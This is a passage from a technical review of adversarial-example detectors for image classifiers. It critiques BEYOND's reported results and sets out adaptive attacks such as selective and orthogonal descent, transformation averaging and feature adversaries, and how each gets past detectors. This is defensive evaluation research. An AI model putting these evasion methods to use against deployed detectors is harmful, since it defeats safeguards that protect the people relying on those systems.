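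For PGD on CIFAR-10, the published numbers themselves show that the experiments differ. A detection rate can only rise as the defender allows more false positives. It is therefore at most 69.50% up to a false positive rate of 3%, at most 82.80% between 3% and 5%, and at most 100% above that. This limits the area under the curve to

$$0.03\times 0.695+0.02\times 0.828+0.95\times 1\approx 0.987 .$$

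The AUC in the main comparison is 99.28%, above this limit, so the same suspicion score on the same images could not have produced both results.

A separate test of different encoders gives an AUC of 96.48% for PGD on CIFAR-10 with SimSiam, which is compatible with the detection rates. An attacked image ranks below a clean one in 3.52% of pairs in that test and in 0.72% in the main comparison. For FGSM on ImageNet, the AUC is also lower in the encoder test, at 92.01% against 97.59%. For PGD on ImageNet, it is slightly higher in the encoder test, at 96.88% against 96.26%.

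It is unclear how much of this is due to the budget. He and colleagues write in their 2022 preprint that BEYOND detects small changes better than large ones, whereas earlier work had found small changes especially difficult to detect. This could explain why the score for PGD on CIFAR-10 is higher at the smaller budget, but PGD on ImageNet shows no such effect. The classifiers also differ between the experiments, and the paper does not state the budget for the encoder test.

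The choice of norm seems to matter little. He et al. ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, an L2 budget of 0.5 and an L1 budget of 8, where L1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all colour values. The detector's AUC was 99.18%, 99.13% and 99.07% respectively. On ImageNet, with larger L2 and L1 budgets, all three AUCs were between 97.14% and 97.26%.

### Copies, encoders and alterations

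Using more than 50 altered copies hardly improves the detection of ordinary PGD attacks. He et al. suggest using fewer where speed is important, since this only slightly reduces detection of such attacks.

The choice of encoder has a larger effect. The table shows AUCs in per cent.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, C&W | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 98.54 | 98.26 | 99.25 | 98.10 |
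| SimSiam | 97.17 | 96.48 | 98.22 | 97.29 |
| BYOL | 97.22 | 94.60 | 98.38 | 97.00 |
| SwAV | 96.29 | 94.81 | 97.62 | 96.91 |
| DeepCluster v2 | 92.68 | 89.28 | 95.32 | not reported |

Training on cluster centres, the explanation He and colleagues give, can only partly account for the weaker results of SwAV and DeepCluster v2. SwAV slightly outperforms BYOL against PGD on CIFAR-10, although BYOL learns by matching altered copies, and it far outperforms DeepCluster v2, which also uses clustering. The accuracy of the label head could also matter, since a more accurate head would agree with the classifier more often on clean images, but the paper reports that accuracy only for SimSiam.

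He and colleagues also conclude from MoCo v3's success that BEYOND works regardless of the encoder's architecture, because MoCo v3 uses a vision transformer and the other encoders use convolutional networks. But the caption of their results describes all the CIFAR encoders as ResNet-18s, which are convolutional. Even if MoCo v3 was a transformer, it was also trained differently from the other encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

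In the encoder test, the attack's objective also affected detection. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD, one that pushes the image towards any wrong class and one that pushes it towards particular classes. On CIFAR-10 with SimSiam, the AUC was 96.60% for the first and 99.45% for the second. The chance that an attacked image looked less suspicious than a clean one was therefore about six times as high for the first version.

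Beyond 50 copies, the type of alteration matters more than the number of copies. Mixing a second image into each copy lowered the average AUC over four attacks from 99.13% to between 94.86% and 95.23% with CutMix, and to between 89.16% and 89.89% with Mixup. He and colleagues argue that mixing images changes the features of clean photographs too much. A blend of a frog and a truck is no longer a clean picture of a frog, so the label head's prediction may differ from the classifier's even when nobody has attacked the original.

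### Independent re-runs

Few researchers outside the original team have tested BEYOND. Yun and colleagues include it in their comparison, but they evidently copied the original figures, since theirs match to the last digit, including the standard deviations over five runs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) discuss BEYOND as related work in *GraphRectify*, but they compare their method for transferring a detector from one classifier to another only with simpler transfer methods.

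In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) used BEYOND as a baseline for their own detector, rebuilding it from the paper because they found no public code. Their detector uses a secret rule to round every colour value in an image to a nearby prime number, then compares the image's neighbourhood among the classifier's embeddings before and after rounding. They tested both detectors on CIFAR-10 but left out ImageNet because of the compute needed for training.

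Their measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks that the detector flags with the share of its alarms that are correct. If $TP$ is the number of attacked images flagged, $FP$ the number of clean images flagged and $FN$ the number of attacks missed, then

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

| Attack | BEYOND, ResNet-18 | BEYOND, vision transformer | Their own detector, ResNet-18 |
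|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Square | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Adversarial patch | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| AdvAD | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| PGN | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| BSR | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

An adversarial patch is a pattern placed on one part of the image. AdvAD uses a diffusion process to make changes that are hard to see, and PGN and BSR are designed to transfer from one network to another. He and colleagues did not test any of these four attacks, so a direct comparison is possible only for PGD and Square Attack.

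F1 scores are not AUCs, but they can be roughly converted to detection rates if half the test images are attacked. That seems likely, because the Mahalanobis detector scores between 0.65 and 0.67 on the vision transformer for all six attacks, and flagging every image in a balanced test would score 0.67. At a false positive rate of 5%, He and colleagues' detection rate of 82.80% for PGD corresponds to an F1 score of 0.88, and the scores of 0.70 and 0.80 that Kaul and colleagues measured would correspond to detection rates of about 57% and 70%.

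The results differ even more for Square Attack. The lower AUC that He and colleagues report for this attack on CIFAR-10 is 98.60%, so an attacked image ranks below a clean one in at most 1.4% of pairs. At a false positive rate of 5%, any missed attack ranks below at least 5% of the clean images, so the detector misses at most 1.4/5, or 28%, of attacks. That gives a detection rate of at least 72% and an F1 score of at least 0.81. Kaul and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.61, which are lower than a detector would get by flagging every image.

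An F1 score depends on the threshold, so a detector that ranks images well could still score poorly if the threshold is badly chosen. Kaul and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method, as He and colleagues were when they ran their baselines. Another possible cause is the apparent error in the printed algorithm, because implementing its similarity test as written would reject the wrong images. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether the rebuilt version contained this error.

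## How does an attacker fool the classifier and the detector at once?

An adaptive attacker can use gradient descent to find images that fool both the classifier and the detector, but standard attacks often make too much progress on fooling one and too little on the other. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust until someone has checked that poor optimisation didn't cause the failure.

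### Two hard constraints

Let $f$ be the classifier, $t$ the wrong class that the attacker wants, and $g(x')$ the detector's suspicion score minus its threshold, so that the detector accepts an image when $g(x')<0$. The attacker needs an image that meets three conditions:

$$d(x,x')\le\epsilon,\qquad f(x')=t,\qquad g(x')<0 .$$

The budget is the easiest condition to meet, because a program can enforce it by clipping each colour value. The other two conditions are non-linear. For example, the images that a neural network labels "truck" form a region with no simple shape, so there is no quick way to move an image to the nearest point inside it.

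Early attacks looked for the smallest change to the input that fooled the classifier, so the hard condition, fooling the classifier, was a constraint. PGD swaps the objective and the constraint. It minimises a classifier loss $L(f,x',t)$, which falls as the classifier moves towards class $t$, and its only constraint is a budget on the size of the change. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that this swap no longer solves the problem once there is a detector, because the attacker must fool both the classifier and the detector. Whichever of these becomes the objective, the other is still a hard constraint.

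The usual way round this is to put both into one objective, with a weight $\lambda$ for the detector:

$$\min_{x'}\; L(f,x',t)+\lambda\, g(x')\quad\text{within the budget.}$$

The weight λ is difficult to choose. Suppose an image has only two colour values, the gradient of the classifier loss is (1, 0), and the gradient of the detector score is (−0.8, 0.6). Both gradients have length 1, and they point in largely opposite directions. Gradient descent moves the image against the combined gradient, (1 − 0.8λ, 0.6λ). A small step lowers the classifier loss only if λ is below 1.25 and lowers the detector score only if λ is above 0.8, so a weight of 1 lowers both.

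If the detector's gradient becomes ten times as long later in the search, the workable range of weights falls to between 0.08 and 0.125. A weight of 1 now makes the classifier loss rise at every step, and no single weight suits both stages. Carlini and Wagner likewise noted that no constant works well throughout their own attack if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude.

### Perturbation waste

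Even a perfect optimiser can settle on the wrong image. Suppose λ is 1 and the search has found two candidates within the budget:

| Candidate | Label | Classifier loss | Detector score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | frog (correct) | 0.9 | −3.0 | −2.1 |
| B | truck (target) | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Only B fools both networks, but A has the lower sum. Bryniarski and colleagues call A's fault perturbation waste. If the attacker's two conditions are $c_1(x')\le 0$ and $c_2(x')\le 0$, an image has perturbation waste when

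$$c_1(x')<-\alpha<0\quad\text{but}\quad c_2(x')>0$$

for some margin $\alpha$, or the same with the conditions exchanged. A's detector score is far below the threshold, and the part of the budget that pushed it there could have gone towards changing the label.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call the more general fault an inconsistent loss, meaning that an input can achieve the best loss without being a successful attack. They circumvented all thirteen of the published defences they examined, although the designers of nearly all of them had tested them with adaptive attacks. Many of the original tests had used an inconsistent loss.

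Carlini and Wagner had earlier avoided the weight by merging classifier and detector into one function. It keeps the classifier's scores $Z_F(x)_i$ for the ordinary classes and adds a class for "adversarial", with the score

$$\big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j ,$$

where $Z_D(x)$ is positive when the detector finds the image suspicious. If the highest ordinary score is 7, for "truck", and $Z_D$ is 0.5, the extra class scores 10.5 and wins. If $Z_D$ is −0.5, it scores 3.5 and "truck" wins. (This requires the highest ordinary score to be positive.) An ordinary targeted attack on the merged function then has to beat the detector as well. Against one detector for handwritten digits, it succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 2.31, compared with 2.05 for attacks on an unprotected classifier.

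### Selective and orthogonal descent

Bryniarski and colleagues propose two attacks that avoid perturbation waste without a weight. Selective descent uses one gradient at a time:

$$\text{gradient used}=\begin{cases}\nabla L(f,x',t) & \text{if } f(x')\ne t,\\ \nabla g(x') & \text{if } f(x')=t.\end{cases}$$

The attack first changes the image to fool only the classifier, until the classifier outputs the target label $t$. It then works only on lowering the detector score, returning to the classifier if a step undoes the label. It keeps lowering the score even after the image fools both networks. This does not hurt the attack, and it helps explain how attacked images can look less suspicious to the detector than clean ones.

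Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, use a slightly different version of selective descent, for an attacker who accepts any wrong label. Their objective includes the classifier loss while the label is still correct and the detector loss while the detector still flags the image. When both conditions hold, the objective is again a sum of the two losses.

Selective descent can waste effort in another way. When the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step on the classifier undoes part of the last step on the detector. Orthogonal descent therefore removes from the chosen gradient its component along the other one. With $a=(1,0)$ for the classifier and $b=(-0.8,0.6)$ for the detector, the calculation is

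$$a-\frac{a\cdot b}{b\cdot b}\,b=(1,0)-(-0.8)(-0.8,0.6)=(1,0)-(0.64,-0.48)=(0.36,0.48).$$

This vector is at right angles to $b$, since 0.36 × (−0.8) + 0.48 × 0.6 = 0. A small move against it lowers the classifier loss without changing the detector score. The matching step for the detector is (0, 0.6), which leaves the classifier loss unchanged.

The gain over selective descent is visible after one step on each network. The figures below are changes per unit of step size, assuming the gradients stay the same.

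| Method | Classifier loss | Detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Selective | −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 |
| Orthogonal | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Orthogonal, steps rescaled to length 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The published formula for orthogonal descent is easy to misread because it subtracts $\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla L}\nabla g$, which in the usual notation is the component of the detector's gradient along the classifier's. In the example, that would give (1, 0) − (−0.8, 0) = (1.8, 0), a longer step in the original direction. Bryniarski and colleagues state that the result should be orthogonal to the detector's gradient, so they evidently mean to subtract the component of the classifier's gradient along the detector's, $\mathrm{proj}_{\nabla g}\nabla L$. Lapid and colleagues use the same notation.

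A programmer can also lose the orthogonality by accident by using standard PGD for the L-infinity norm, which keeps only the sign of each entry. This turns (0.36, 0.48) into (1, 1), and a step against (1, 1) raises the detector score by 0.2 per unit of step size. Bryniarski and colleagues write their updates without taking the sign.

If the gradients are exactly opposite, the subtraction leaves nothing and the attack stalls. Any smaller angle leaves some directions that lower both losses, as in the example, where the gradients are 143° apart. An image with thousands of colour values offers many more directions than an image with two.

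### The test on four detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues tried the attacks on four published detectors that nobody had broken before:

- The honeypot defence trains the classifier with planted weaknesses, so that attacks tend to exploit them. The detector flags an image if its inner features resemble those that a planted pattern produces.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network to recognise attacks from the classifier's inner activations.
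- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier that first transforms the image.
- The steganalysis detector, SPAM, looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, a technique from the search for messages hidden in images.

Attack success was measured as the success rate at N, or SR@N, which is the share of attacked images that the classifier assigns to the target class and the detector accepts. The defender first sets the detector's threshold so that it flags N% of clean images. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of attacked images reached the target class and none were flagged, or that all of them reached it and 6% were flagged.

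The table gives the success rate, in per cent, of the better of the two attacks in each case. SPAM was tested on ImageNet with orthogonal descent only, and the others were tested on CIFAR-10 with both attacks. All budgets are in the L-infinity norm.

| Detector | Originally reported | SR@5, budget 0.01 | SR@50, budget 0.01 | SR@5, budget 8/255 | SR@50, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 92 |
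| DLA | at most 13 | 83 | 44.1 | 100 | 86.5 |
| SID | at most 9 | 93.1 | 76.6 | 100 | 98.4 |
| SPAM | 3 | 98.8 | 54 | 100 | 62 |

Bryniarski and colleagues summarise this as reducing the classifier's accuracy to 0% while keeping the detector's AUC below 50%. At the usual budget of 8/255, every attack succeeded at a false positive rate of 5%. Most still succeeded when the detector rejected half of all clean images, which is too many for practical use. At the smaller budget, DLA stopped 17% of the attacks, so the result there is less complete than the summary suggests. SPAM's AUC was almost exactly 50%.

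Neither attack is always better. Against DLA at the smaller budget, selective descent succeeded 83% of the time and orthogonal descent 37.4%. Against SID at the same budget and a false positive rate of 50%, orthogonal descent succeeded 76.6% of the time and selective descent 49.1%. An evaluator who tried only one attack could seriously overestimate a detector's robustness.

The designers of the honeypot and DLA defences confirmed that the attacked images evaded detection. The SPAM test is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector and replaced its final classifier with a small neural network. They were testing whether the pixel statistics can reliably reveal attacks, rather than testing the complete original system.

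All the attacks had a random target. For each image, the program picked one of the wrong classes and kept it, even if another class would have been easier to reach. This makes the successes more impressive, but it makes failures hard to interpret. If an attack on a CIFAR-10 image succeeds for a random target 37.4% of the time, one might credit the defence with stopping the other 62.6%. A real attacker who needs only some wrong label can try all nine. If the nine outcomes were independent, at least one would succeed for

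$$1-0.626^9\approx 98.5\%$$

of images. They are not independent, since some images are harder to attack than others, so the true figure would be lower. But one minus the success rate for a random target can be far above the robust accuracy with detection, which requires the system to withstand every change within the budget.

### Attacking altered copies

A detector built from altered copies adds many more outputs to control. An attack computed for one crop may fail for the next. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, deal with this by averaging over transformations. If $T$ is the collection of possible alterations and $F$ is whatever loss the attacker wants to lower, the attacker uses

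$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim T}\,F(w(x'))\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla F(w_i(x')),$$

with a fresh sample of $n$ alterations at each step. A change that helps for one crop and hurts for another largely cancels out, and what remains works for most of them.

One defence that Athalye and colleagues tested shows why the sample matters. It randomly resized and padded each ImageNet picture before classifying it. Its designers had attacked it using a small set of fixed resizing patterns, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they thought an attack over many more patterns would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the whole range of patterns and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten random trials.

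An attacker who knows BEYOND's fixed seed doesn't need to sample and can average over the detector's own 50 copies.

The counts are the next obstacle. A copy either passes the similarity threshold or fails it, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves the count unchanged and its gradient is zero. He and colleagues therefore replace both counts with averages in their own adaptive attack. In the notation used for BEYOND earlier, with $x'_i$ for the copies, the attacker minimises

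$$L_{\text{classifier}}(x')+\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}L_{\text{head}}(x'_i)-\alpha\,\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}\cos\big(r(x'),r(x'_i)\big).$$

The two losses fall as the predictions of the classifier and the label head move towards the target class. The last term rewards similarity between the image and its copies, and He and colleagues found the attack most effective with a weight $\alpha$ of 1.

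Because this objective averages similarity over the copies, the attack can use part of the perturbation to improve copies that already pass. Suppose a copy passes when its similarity is above 0.80, and the detector requires 38 of the 50 copies to pass. If one image has 25 copies at 0.99 and 25 at 0.75, its average is 0.87, but only 25 copies pass. If another has all 50 copies at 0.82, its average is lower, but every copy passes. The attack would favour the first image, which the detector rejects. A penalty of $\max(0,\,0.80-\cos)$ for each copy would avoid this, because copies that already pass would no longer affect the objective.

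The BEYOND paper's confusion of cosine similarity with cosine distance also affects the last term. The minus sign is correct for similarity, but with distance, which a footnote describes, the attack would push the copies away from the image and help the detector. The attack defeats BEYOND at large budgets, which suggests that the code uses the correct sign.

Other detectors contain steps such as rounding, which also have no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues run the real step when they compute the output and use a smooth stand-in only when they compute the gradient. For rounding, the stand-in can be a function that leaves its input unchanged. When they also used the stand-in to compute the output, the attack worked much worse or failed, because it optimised against a system that the defender doesn't use.

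### Attacking stored neighbours

Nearest-neighbour search has a similar problem. The list of neighbours stays the same until one stored image overtakes another, and then it changes abruptly. A soft minimum gives the attacker a smooth substitute. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, use one to generate attacks for training a detector, where it measures how close an image's activations lie to those typical of competing classes. For distances $d_1,\dots,d_n$ it is

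$$-\gamma\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-d_i/\gamma},$$

where a smaller $\gamma$ brings it closer to the true minimum. The same formula works for distances to stored images. With their value of $\gamma=0.25$ and distances of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3, it gives 0.86. The three images contribute 57%, 26% and 17% of the gradient, so the attack can move towards all of them before any becomes the nearest.

An attacker can also skip the neighbour search and copy the position of a clean image. Tramèr and colleagues recommend such "feature adversaries" against many kinds of detector. The attacker picks an ordinary photograph $x^*$ of the target class and minimises

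$$\|e(x')-e(x^*)\|^2$$

within the budget, where $e$ is the embedding that the detector reads. If the two embeddings end up a distance $r$ apart, the triangle inequality guarantees that the attacked image's distance to any stored image differs from that of $x^*$ by at most $r$. If $x^*$ is on average 5.0 away from its ten nearest stored images and $r$ is 0.4, the attacked image is at most 5.4 away from its own ten nearest. A detector that accepts a score of 5.4 for clean photographs must accept the attacked one too.

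When the classifier and the detector use the same embedding, this one objective can fool both, so the attacker doesn't have to choose a weight to balance separate objectives. The smallest $r$ the attacker can reach depends on the budget and on $x^*$, so a stored image that is already fairly close is a good first choice for $x^*$.

Because BEYOND checks altered copies of the image, the attacker would have to match the encoder's output for each copy to its output for the corresponding copy of the clean photograph $x^*$, and separately fool the classifier. If all the outputs matched exactly and the classifier gave the attacked image the same label as $x^*$, BEYOND's two counts would be the same for both images.

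### Telling robustness from gradient masking

He and colleagues argue that the gradients of BEYOND's two tests point in opposite directions and cancel. This certainly hampers an attack that adds the gradients together, but it does not show that no image within the budget passes both tests, which robustness requires. If some images within the budget do pass both, the cancellation is only a form of gradient masking.

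Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

- Attacks that take a single step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with it.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not succeed every time.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

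Athalye and colleagues had found the problem in seven of nine defences presented at a single conference in 2018. One of these defences recoded each colour value as a string of zeros and ones and added adversarial training. Its designers measured 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack, but attacks transferred from a different network reduced it to 67%. The white-box attack should have reduced accuracy at least as much, because it had more information about the defended network. Using a smooth approximation of the recoding in their attack, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves alone.

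The test with an unlimited budget also works for detectors. An attacker who can change every colour value by any amount can replace the frog with a clean photograph of a truck that the detector accepts. A perfect attack would therefore always succeed, so a success rate below 100% means the optimiser or the loss has a weakness. The attack by He and colleagues passes this test, because it breaks BEYOND completely at budgets above 16/255. But an attack that succeeds with a large budget may still miss solutions at 8/255, where they are rarer.

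Passing all five tests doesn't prove that a defence is free of gradient masking, because the list doesn't cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had acknowledged. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had come to treat the list as sufficient proof.

An evaluator also has to run the attack for long enough. If success rises from 40% after 100 steps to 55% after 1,000 and 70% after 10,000, the attack is still improving, and stopping at 100 would have overstated the defence's robustness by at least 30 percentage points. The success rate should level off before anyone reports a result. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed, and reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, since a detector is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead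 of one.

An evaluation should combine several attacks image by image. If one attack succeeds on images 1 to 60 of 100 and another on images 41 to 100, each has a success rate of 60%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image. Let $s(a,x)$ be 1 when the defence withstands attack $a$ on image $x$ and 0 otherwise. The right measure is the average of $\min_a s(a,x)$ over all images, which is 0 here. Using only the strongest single attack would suggest that the defence withstands attack on 40% of images.

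Combining attacks is worthwhile only if they differ enough. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector on CIFAR-10 with three L-infinity attacks, and each got between 57.1% and 57.5% of its successful adversarial examples past the detector. All three attacks are forms of PGD or end with it, so their close agreement is weak evidence that no better attack exists. Tramèr and colleagues advise trying gradient-free attacks when a loss is hard to differentiate.

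Attacking each component alone helps to show why a combined attack fails. If an attack cannot defeat the similarity test alone, even at a large budget, its loss or optimiser probably needs work. If it defeats each test separately but not both together, as He and colleagues found for BEYOND at 16/255, the difficulty lies in combining the goals, and selective and orthogonal descent are the obvious methods to try next. Tramèr and colleagues often found that attacking one or two parts of a complicated defence was enough to defeat it, which allowed a simpler attack than the designers had used.

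In their own evaluation, Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked every detector through its own score, verified that each retained image stayed within the budget and reached its target class, and reported how often the attacks fooled the classifier, which was at least 96.4% of the time. Without that last figure, a reader can't tell whether a low rate of undetected attacks reflects a good detector or an attack that seldom changed the label. Attacking each score directly also made a large difference to the comparison, with a simplified Mahalanobis detector reaching an AUC of only 0.55% on CIFAR-10.

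## What is left of detection when the attacker knows the detector?

An attacker who knows the detector can get past most neighbourhood detectors within the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. BEYOND still stops many attacks at a budget of 0.01. It also scores highly at 8/255 when it protects an adversarially trained classifier, but the detector may contribute little to that score.

### Detectors that compare an image with stored data

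Kernel density was one of the first neighbourhood scores to fail. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues proposed flagging an image if few training images of the predicted class lie near it in the classifier's last hidden layer. Carlini and Wagner tested the idea that year. When the attacker ignored the detector, it worked on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10. They then added a penalty for low density to the attack's loss, and the detector failed on the digits too.

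Athalye and colleagues attacked LID without adapting the attack to it. They left the detector out of the optimisation and made the classifier very confident in the wrong label. LID could not detect the resulting images, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, attacked deep k-nearest neighbours using a smooth approximation of the neighbour search. On an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, their attack was only moderately better than simple attacks, but on the deep version it was much better than earlier attacks. He et al. write that adaptive attacks can also bypass the latent neighbourhood graph, though they report no adaptive results of their own for either method.

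GeoDetect applies such scores to image-text encoders and includes an adaptive test. In this test, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues subtract the suspicion score, weighted by 0.1, from the loss that their attack maximises. The table shows the AUC in per cent for image-text retrieval on Flickr30k.

| Model and target of the attack | k-NN, attacker unaware | k-NN, attacker aware | LID, attacker unaware | LID, attacker aware |
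|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50), image embedding | 99.99 | 67.82 | 98.45 | 83.81 |
| CLIP (vision transformer), image embedding | 100 | 61.16 | 99.37 | 31.56 |
| ALBEF, image embedding | 99.75 | 51.38 | 94.99 | 71.78 |
| ALBEF, fused embedding | 54.84 | 49.82 | 74.26 | 89.83 |
| TCL, image embedding | 96.10 | 51.27 | 90.88 | 77.15 |
| TCL, fused embedding | 32.89 | 50.57 | 84.72 | 91.83 |

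On COCO, another set of captioned photographs, the k-NN score did somewhat better against the aware attacker, with AUCs between 67.68% and 74.47%, while LID's AUCs stayed between 83.82% and 94.67%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect still reliably separates attacked from clean images. That conclusion is hard to accept for the k-NN score on ALBEF and TCL, where it is close to guessing, or for LID on the CLIP transformer, where it usually ranks attacked images as cleaner than unattacked ones.

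The higher AUCs are doubtful too. Knowing about a detector can't hurt an attacker, who is free to ignore it. Yet three of the four AUCs for attacks on the fused embedding are higher when the attacker knows about the detector. The adaptive attack is therefore weaker than the ordinary one in these three cases, and the fair score is the lower of the two. For LID on TCL, that is 84.72% instead of 91.83%.

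Several choices may have weakened the attack. It uses only one weight. For CLIP, it computes LID from 20 neighbours, while the detector uses 100. The attacker also optimises against a different batch of reference images from the one the detector uses. Even if a defender kept the batch secret, an attacker could average the score over many batches, as Athalye and colleagues average over random alterations. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tried selective descent and again described the detector as robust.

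Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attack nearest-neighbour distances in DINOv2, a purely visual self-supervised encoder. Their detector looks for defects in photographs of manufactured objects, so a high score indicates a defect rather than an attack, but the scoring works in the same way. DINOv2 divides a photograph into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and gives each patch an embedding. The detector measures the cosine distance from each patch to the nearest patch in a few stored photographs of normal objects. The image's score is the mean of the largest 1% of these distances.

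To get usable gradients, they train a small network to predict the distance from a patch's embedding, using 50 more photographs of normal objects. Its predictions have a rank correlation above 0.85 with the true distances in every category. They then run PGD through this network for 20 steps with a budget of 8/255. With four stored photographs, the AUC on the MVTec-AD dataset falls from 97.5% to 25.8%.

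This drop overstates the danger to a detector of adversarial examples. The attack raises the scores of normal objects and lowers those of defective ones, but someone trying to get an adversarial example past a detector can alter only the attacked images.

Their defence has two parts. The first scores eight copies of the image, seven of them shifted by up to seven pixels in each direction, and takes the median score for each patch. The second is a small network that moves disturbed embeddings back towards clean ones. Together they raise the AUC under the same attack to 76.2%. The shifted copies alone reach 53.7% and the network alone reaches 78.4%, so the copies contribute little to image-level detection here, though they do help to locate the defect.

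An attack that also accounts for the defence, by averaging its gradients over ten random shifts, lowers the AUC to 67.1%. On VisA, another defect dataset, this attack lowers the AUC to 62.5%, but the simpler attack lowers it slightly further, to 61.8%. The VisA result shows that Khan and Krawczyk's adaptive attack isn't always the strongest one, although they consider gradient masking ruled out.

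### Do BEYOND's two tests conflict?

He et al. argue that BEYOND can withstand adaptive attacks because its two tests place opposite requirements on an attacker. They say that lowering one part of their attack loss raises another.

As in their argument about ordinary attacks, they treat the networks as linear near the clean image $x$ and assume that altering it barely changes the outputs. For an attack $\delta$ and an alteration $W$, with $C$ for the encoder and its label head and $r$ for the embedding, they write

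$$C(x_i')-C(x)\approx\nabla C(x)\,W\delta,\qquad r(x_i')-r(x)\approx\nabla r(x)\,W\delta,$$

where $x_i'$ is an altered copy of the attacked image. To pass the label test, the copies need a new label, so the first difference must be large. According to the argument, passing the similarity test requires the second difference to be small. The attacker would therefore need a large $\delta$ for one test and a small $\delta$ for the other. Since both heads sit on the same encoder, the gradients would cancel.

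The second half of this argument measures the wrong distance. (The objection is analysis, not a published result.) It compares the copies with $r(x)$, the embedding of the clean image, which the detector never sees. The detector compares them with the input as received, $x'=x+\delta$. Under the same approximations, that difference is

$$r(x_i')-r(x')\approx\nabla r(x)\,(W\delta-\delta).$$

This is small whenever the attack moves the input and its copies by the same amount in the same direction, however large the move. An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings shows the difference. Frogs lie near (10, 0) and trucks near (0, 10). The clean image is a frog at (10, 0), and a copy passes the similarity test if its cosine similarity to the input is above 0.80. In this example, the attack has already made the classifier label the image a truck.

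| Input's embedding | Copies' embedding | Distance from copies to clean image | Similarity of copies to input | Label of copies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | (10, 1) | 1.0 | 1.00 | frog | rejected by label test |
| (10, 0) | (4, 8) | 10.0 | 0.45 | truck | rejected by similarity test |
| (4, 8) | (3, 9) | 11.4 | 0.99 | truck | accepted |

The copies in the last row have moved furthest from the clean image, and they pass both tests. The attack loss is correct here because it compares the copies with the attacked input. Only the explanation of why the attack should fail uses the clean image.

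The argument is also based only on the size of $\delta$. An image has thousands of colour values, and changes of the same size can have very different effects on the label and on the similarity.

The attack can still be hard. If an embedding has 512 entries, making the embeddings of 50 copies exactly match the input's imposes 25,600 conditions, while a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 colour values to adjust. But the attacker only needs enough copies to pass the threshold, and many of the copies look alike. Experiments are needed to show whether a small perturbation budget allows this for a given image.

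He and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for the conflict. The first compares the signs of the two gradients at each colour value and finds many opposite signs. The rate of conflict falls as the perturbation grows and then levels off. But two unrelated gradients would have opposite signs at about half of all colour values, so the rate is weak evidence of conflict unless it is well above 50%. Even if the gradients conflict strongly, an attack that uses orthogonal descent could still work.

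A later detector, RLT, shows that an attacker can often fool both the classifier and the detector even when the two goals conflict. Yun and colleagues measured the conflict on 1,000 images that PGD had successfully attacked. The median cosine between the gradient for fooling the classifier and the gradient for lowering one of RLT's two scores was −0.762, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. At the median angle, removing the part of one gradient that works against the other still leaves $\sqrt{1-0.762^2}$, or about 65%, of its length. Against an attack on the combined score at 8/255, the system withstood only 20.72% to 23.39% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, depending on the weight.

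Attacks with a single goal provide the second kind of evidence. At a budget of 16/255, an attack on only label consistency or only representation similarity defeats a detector that uses just that test, while an attack on both is less successful against the full detector. This is good evidence that, with this attack, two tests are harder to pass than one, though the difficulty may come from the way the attack combines its two goals in a weighted sum.

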